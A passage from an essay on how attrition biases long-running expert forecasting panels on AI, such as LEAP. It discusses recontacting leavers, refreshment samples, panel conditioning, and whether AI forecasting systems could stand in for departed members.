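The method also depends on nearly all of the 20 replying. Suppose only ten do, with an average of 2049, and the other ten would have averaged 2057. The estimate becomes 0.6 × 2045 + 0.4 × 2049, or 2046.6, which removes only half of the error. The organisers can't see the 2057, so they don't know how much error is left. The views of about 20% of the original group are still missing, compared with 40% before. If the missing answers could be anything from 2027 to 2199, the group's mean could be anywhere from 2042 to 2077, a range about half as wide as before.

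Asking again can get a high response rate. Smith (2009), in *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey*, describes a study of about 165,000 nurses, of whom 27% replied in California and 39% in Pennsylvania. The researchers then drew a random sample of 1,300 nurses who hadn't replied, offered them money and sent a shorter questionnaire. Of these, 91% answered, which Smith credits mostly to the shorter questionnaire. These nurses had never taken part, so this is evidence about nonresponse at entry. People who have left a forecasting panel agreed to take part once, and the organisers should already have their contact details.

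The follow-up also showed that groups can differ in personal characteristics without differing in opinion. In California, men made up 6.0% of the nurses who replied the first time and 10.6% of those in the follow-up. The two groups also differed by race and national origin, but they gave their hospitals the same average rating, 2.18 on a four-point scale. Similarly, a shortage of lab employees among the forecasters who stayed in LEAP wouldn't prove that its forecasts are off.

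When the two groups agree, the follow-up makes the estimate worse. A few hundred Californian nurses represented the 73% who hadn't replied, so the combined hospital rating had more than four times the error of the original one. Smith points out that nobody can know whether the groups agree without doing the follow-up. In the forecasting example, Smith's formulas imply that recontacting 20 people improves the estimate if leavers and stayers differ by more than about 1.3 years. Recontacting 30 would make the combined estimate about as precise as the stayers' average alone, with no bias from leaving.

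Zhang and colleagues tried to recontact everyone from the 2016 survey, not a random sample. Only 14% of those who replied had a first degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. In the new sample surveyed in 2019, researchers with first degrees from Asia gave timelines about half as long as those with first degrees from North America, so the people who came back may have leaned towards later dates. The evidence for this is weak, since no characteristic significantly predicted who replied when Zhang and colleagues considered them all together. Still, pursuing a random 60 of the original 352 researchers by phone, and paying them properly, might have revealed more about the whole group than the 84 replies did.

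Metaculus could try this with people like Ines by sending a short message to 200 randomly chosen inactive forecasters on the general AI question, asking whether they still stand by their old dates. Some would probably answer without having read much about AI for years. Their answers would still show what the original crowd now believes, but they might not make the forecast more accurate.

### Following the same people

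The easiest option is to report changes only among people who answered on both dates, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. This prevents changes in who responds from affecting the trend.

People who leave the panel can still affect the level of its average forecast. Suppose the first average for all 200 people was 2050, and the 120 who stayed later moved their own average from 2048 to 2045. The organisers can correctly report that the stayers' average moved three years earlier. If they also publish 2045 as the panel's current view, they leave out the other 80 people, whose first average was 2053.

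A simple compromise is to move the original 2050 forecast three years earlier, the same shift the stayers made, which gives 2047. This would be right if leavers had changed their forecasts as much as stayers. In the recontact example, leavers hadn't changed theirs at all and the true figure was 2048.2, so the compromise removes most of the error.

Matched comparisons only work if the question stays the same. Zhang and colleagues kept the 2016 definition of high-level machine intelligence for the people they recontacted, and compared only those who had seen the same question format both times. Some researchers gave the number of years until such machines had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing, while others gave the probability that the machines would exist within a fixed number of years. In the new sample, the first format produced timelines 57% shorter than the second. Switching formats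 between waves could easily shift a panel's results more than attrition would.

The matched group also shrinks. If 95% of the remaining members answer each new wave, only about 54% of the original group is left after twelve new waves. Organisers can use more people's answers by comparing each wave with the one before and adding up the changes, because someone who leaves in the tenth wave still contributes to the first eight comparisons. But small errors add up too. If each monthly comparison misses one month of movement because the people who leave would have moved their dates earlier, the total is off by nearly three years by Wave 36.

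### New people from the old list

A refreshment sample is a group of new people, drawn from the panel's original population, who answer the same questions as the panel in a later wave. Hirano, Imbens and colleagues showed in *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples* that such a sample lets researchers test whether forecasts are missing at random, which they can't do with the panel's data alone.

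Suppose we ask a panel of 200 people whether general AI will arrive by 2040, and 100 say yes and 100 say no. In the second wave, 60 people from each side answer again. Of those who first said yes, 48 still do, and of those who first said no, 12 have switched to yes. Half of the people who answered again now say yes. Weighting them by their first answers doesn't change that share, because the same proportion of each side answered again.

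The organisers also question a refreshment sample of new people, and 60% say yes. If the new people represent the same population, about 120 of the original 200 would now say yes. Only 60 of those are stayers, so the other 60 must be among the 80 leavers. So 75% of leavers would now say yes, compared with 50% of stayers, which means leaving was related to what people think now.

To work out which leavers changed their minds, the analyst needs a model. Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013), in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies*, explain the one that Hirano and colleagues proposed:

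log odds of staying = a + b × first answer + c × current answer

If c is zero, forecasts are missing at random and weighting is enough. If b is zero, leaving depends only on current views. We can use the refreshment sample to distinguish between these cases. In the example, the model implies that about 38 of the 60 leavers who now say yes also said yes the first time, while 22 said no. So 55% of the leavers who first said no have changed their minds, compared with 20% of the stayers who first said no.

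The model assumes that a person's current answer has the same effect on their odds of staying in the panel, whatever their first answer was. This assumption would fail if sceptics who changed their minds took jobs at AI companies and left the panel, while people who had always expected AI soon kept answering. When Deng and colleagues simulated attrition that broke the assumption, several of the model's estimates were badly wrong.

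Small refreshment samples also make the estimate for leavers imprecise. If the refreshment sample has 100 people, its 60% figure has a standard error of about five points. The estimate for leavers then has a standard error of about 12 points, because the calculation divides by their 40% share. Deng and colleagues' simulations used 10,000 panel members and 5,000 new people, many more than any panel of AI experts could recruit.

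The researchers also applied the method to a panel of American voters during the 2008 presidential election. By October, 65.0% of the remaining panel said they had thought "a lot" about the candidates, compared with 72.2% of a new sample. The new respondents were somewhat older, and older people tended to be more interested. But even after they allowed for age and other characteristics, the researchers found that people who were very interested in October seemed more likely to have left. Weighting by first answers alone wouldn't have corrected for this.

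It's hard to recruit new AI experts from the same population as the original panel. LEAP built its recruitment lists in 2025. Someone who published their first AI paper in 2026 belongs in a survey of today's experts, but including them in a refreshment sample would mix up experts leaving the panel with new experts entering the field. The organisers would need to find people who met the 2025 criteria in 2025, wherever they work now.

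The same kind of person would also have to accept the invitation each time. In the voter panel, 77% of those invited joined at the start, compared with about 7% for LEAP. If AI has become a much bigger topic since 2025, the 7% who accept now could be quite different from the 7% who accepted then, and the difference would look like an effect of attrition.

### Can another study check LEAP?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey whose respondents superficially resemble a refreshment sample. Of the 4,866 economists, AI industry staff and AI policy researchers invited, 147 completed the survey, and 121 remained after the researchers removed people who didn't meet their criteria. LEAP's members answered a shorter version in February 2026, and the study's appendix compares the two sets of forecasts.

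One question asked for the probability that AI progress by 2030 would best match a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. LEAP's members gave higher probabilities than the new sample did. If the new sample answered as LEAP's original members would now, the gap would suggest that LEAP had lost sceptics. The table shows the gap and the share of each group still answering LEAP's surveys. The shares are approximate because some people joined late.

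| Group | Median in the new study | Median in LEAP | Gap in points | Share of LEAP's early members still answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 10 | 79% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 15% | 23% | 8 | 65% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 5 | 92% |
| Public | 19% | 20% | 1 | 50% |

The gap doesn't follow attrition. LEAP had lost about half of its public sample, and that group shows almost no gap. It had lost very few superforecasters, yet they gave the rapid scenario one and a half times the probability that superforecasters in the new study did. Something other than attrition must explain at least part of the difference.

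Several differences between the new study and LEAP are possible explanations. The new study recruited from different lists and had no separate group of computer scientists. Economists made up 57% of its experts, compared with 23% of LEAP's. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026, while LEAP's members answered between 9 February and 2 March, after more months of AI news. It also took participants eight hours on average, long enough to deter less patient people.

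So the study doesn't work as a test for attrition, but it is a useful rough check on LEAP's conclusions about the economy. The two groups' economic forecasts were close. The median expert expected annual growth of 2.5% around 2030 in the new study and 2.7% in LEAP.

Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour, so paying the 147 for eight hours each would have cost nearly $120,000. A refreshment sample of 150 people answering one ordinary LEAP survey would cost about $25,000 at the panel's usual rate. Recruiting them would take over 2,000 invitations if 7% accepted, or about 5,000 at the new study's rate of 3%.

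### When answering changes the answer

Taking part in a panel can change what people think, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. According to Deng and colleagues, earlier research found substantial effects in an American election study that used 90-minute in-person interviews. The 2008 voter panel, which used 10- to 15-minute online interviews, showed few effects. LEAP's surveys fall in between, but they come every month and ask for written reasons. An economist who has spent a year explaining forecasts about AI benchmarks probably knows more about them than colleagues who declined the invitation.

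Answering repeatedly may make the panel more accurate, but it also makes it less representative. A refreshment sample alone can't separate this effect from attrition, because stayers differ from new recruits both in having answered before and in having stayed. Recontacting leavers helps separate the two. Suppose the average forecast is 2045 among stayers, 2048.2 in the original group including recontacted leavers, and 2051 in a refreshment sample. Attrition accounts for 3.2 years of the six-year gap between stayers and new recruits. The other 2.8 years must come from something else, such as the experience of answering or a change in who accepts invitations.

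Rotating panels avoid some of these difficulties by adding a new group at regular intervals, so newcomers take their first survey alongside members who have taken earlier ones. If LEAP recruited 60 new experts every year from lists it kept up to date, it could compare newcomers with veterans on every repeated question. It could also report how a current set of experts differs from the 2025 set.

### Could AI forecasters replace the leavers?

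An AI forecasting system can answer every open question again each day. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He is a forecaster who works with a company that builds such systems, so he has an interest in their success. However, recent contests support his view that they now forecast nearly as well as skilled humans.

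ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found a similar result in a Metaculus contest. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

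Choosing the right bots still matters. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored about 12 points below the professionals. Replacing forecasters who leave with whatever bots are available could therefore make the aggregate worse, and picking the best bots requires a record of how they did on resolved questions.

ForecastBench also has a problem with inactive forecasters. The institute last collected forecasts from its superforecasters in 2024 and has extrapolated their performance since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, which isn't how superforecasters normally work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it also has an interest in the answer. But the institute agrees that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to ask superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

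All of this evidence concerns short-term questions. The 297 questions in Metaculus's spring contest resolved between January and May 2026, so they can't show whether a system is good at forecasting AI's impact by 2040.

Even a perfectly accurate system wouldn't reveal what the leavers believe. If it gives 2031 for general AI, Ines may still think 2045. An analyst could instead ask it to predict her answer, using her old forecast and anything else she wrote on the site. The analyst can test these predictions on stayers, whose second forecasts are known, but as with statistical methods of filling in missing data, they may be worse for people who left. To check, the organisers could have the system predict the answers of 20 randomly chosen leavers, phone those 20, and trust its predictions for the other 60 only if it had done well.

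An AI system's forecast may not be a separate opinion either. Good Judgment points to an earlier result in which GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices in its instructions. Newer systems may think more independently, but any of them can look up the Metaculus median for general AI. If they do, adding their forecasts to that median would count the same human opinions twice.

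Running a system many times doesn't help much. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.9, 100 runs are only about as informative as 1.1 independent forecasters. But on a site that gave bots the same recency weights as people, a few dozen bots that updated every day could dominate the aggregate.

AI progress may also be an unusually bad subject for these systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, before the end of the year. It solved one in November. If people and machines make the same mistake, replacing one with the other won't fix it. However, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the median human forecast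 for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, although too low on AI companies' revenue.

AI forecasters may be most useful as a comparison. A system that stays the same has no attrition, so when its forecast changes, new information is the likely reason. If a panel's date moves by six years in a month when the system's moves by one year, the organisers have a good reason to check who left the panel. But if the developer replaces the system's underlying model, its forecast can also jump because of a composition effect, since a different forecaster is now answering.

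### Giving people reasons to stay

Keeping forecasters is probably easier than finding them again. Monthly surveys are demanding even when they involve no forecasting. Deng and colleagues report that an American election panel that interviewed its members monthly in 2008 and 2009 lost 36% of them in less than a year.

Paying for each completed wave, as LEAP does, gives members a reason to answer the next one. Organisers can also pay more to people who seem likely to leave. In its later waves, the 2008 voter panel paid a bonus to members who had earlier taken more than seven days to respond. Deng and colleagues suspect that the bonus explains their surprising result. People with little interest in the election were more likely to get it, which may have kept a larger share of them in the panel than of the most interested people. A bonus can therefore reduce the total number of people who leave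 but create a new imbalance. Organisers who offer one should check whose retention improves and avoid announcing that slow replies earn more money, because members who usually reply promptly may start waiting a week.

Interim scores on short-term questions could give members a reason to return while the long-term questions are still open. They could also drive away people who do badly, or do more to encourage people who enjoy short-term puzzles than people who know the most about the long run. LEAP could test this by showing scores to a random half of its members and comparing how many in each half are still answering a year later.

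Asking fewer questions may be the most promising change, given how much the shorter questionnaire seems to have helped with the nurses. LEAP could give each member a random half of every survey. With 260 experts, each question would get about 130 answers. For a date with a standard deviation of ten years, the standard error of the mean would rise from about 0.6 years to 0.9, a small increase compared with the three-year error from missing leavers in the earlier example. The questions that LEAP plans to repeat could still go to everyone, so that as many people as possible answer them twice.
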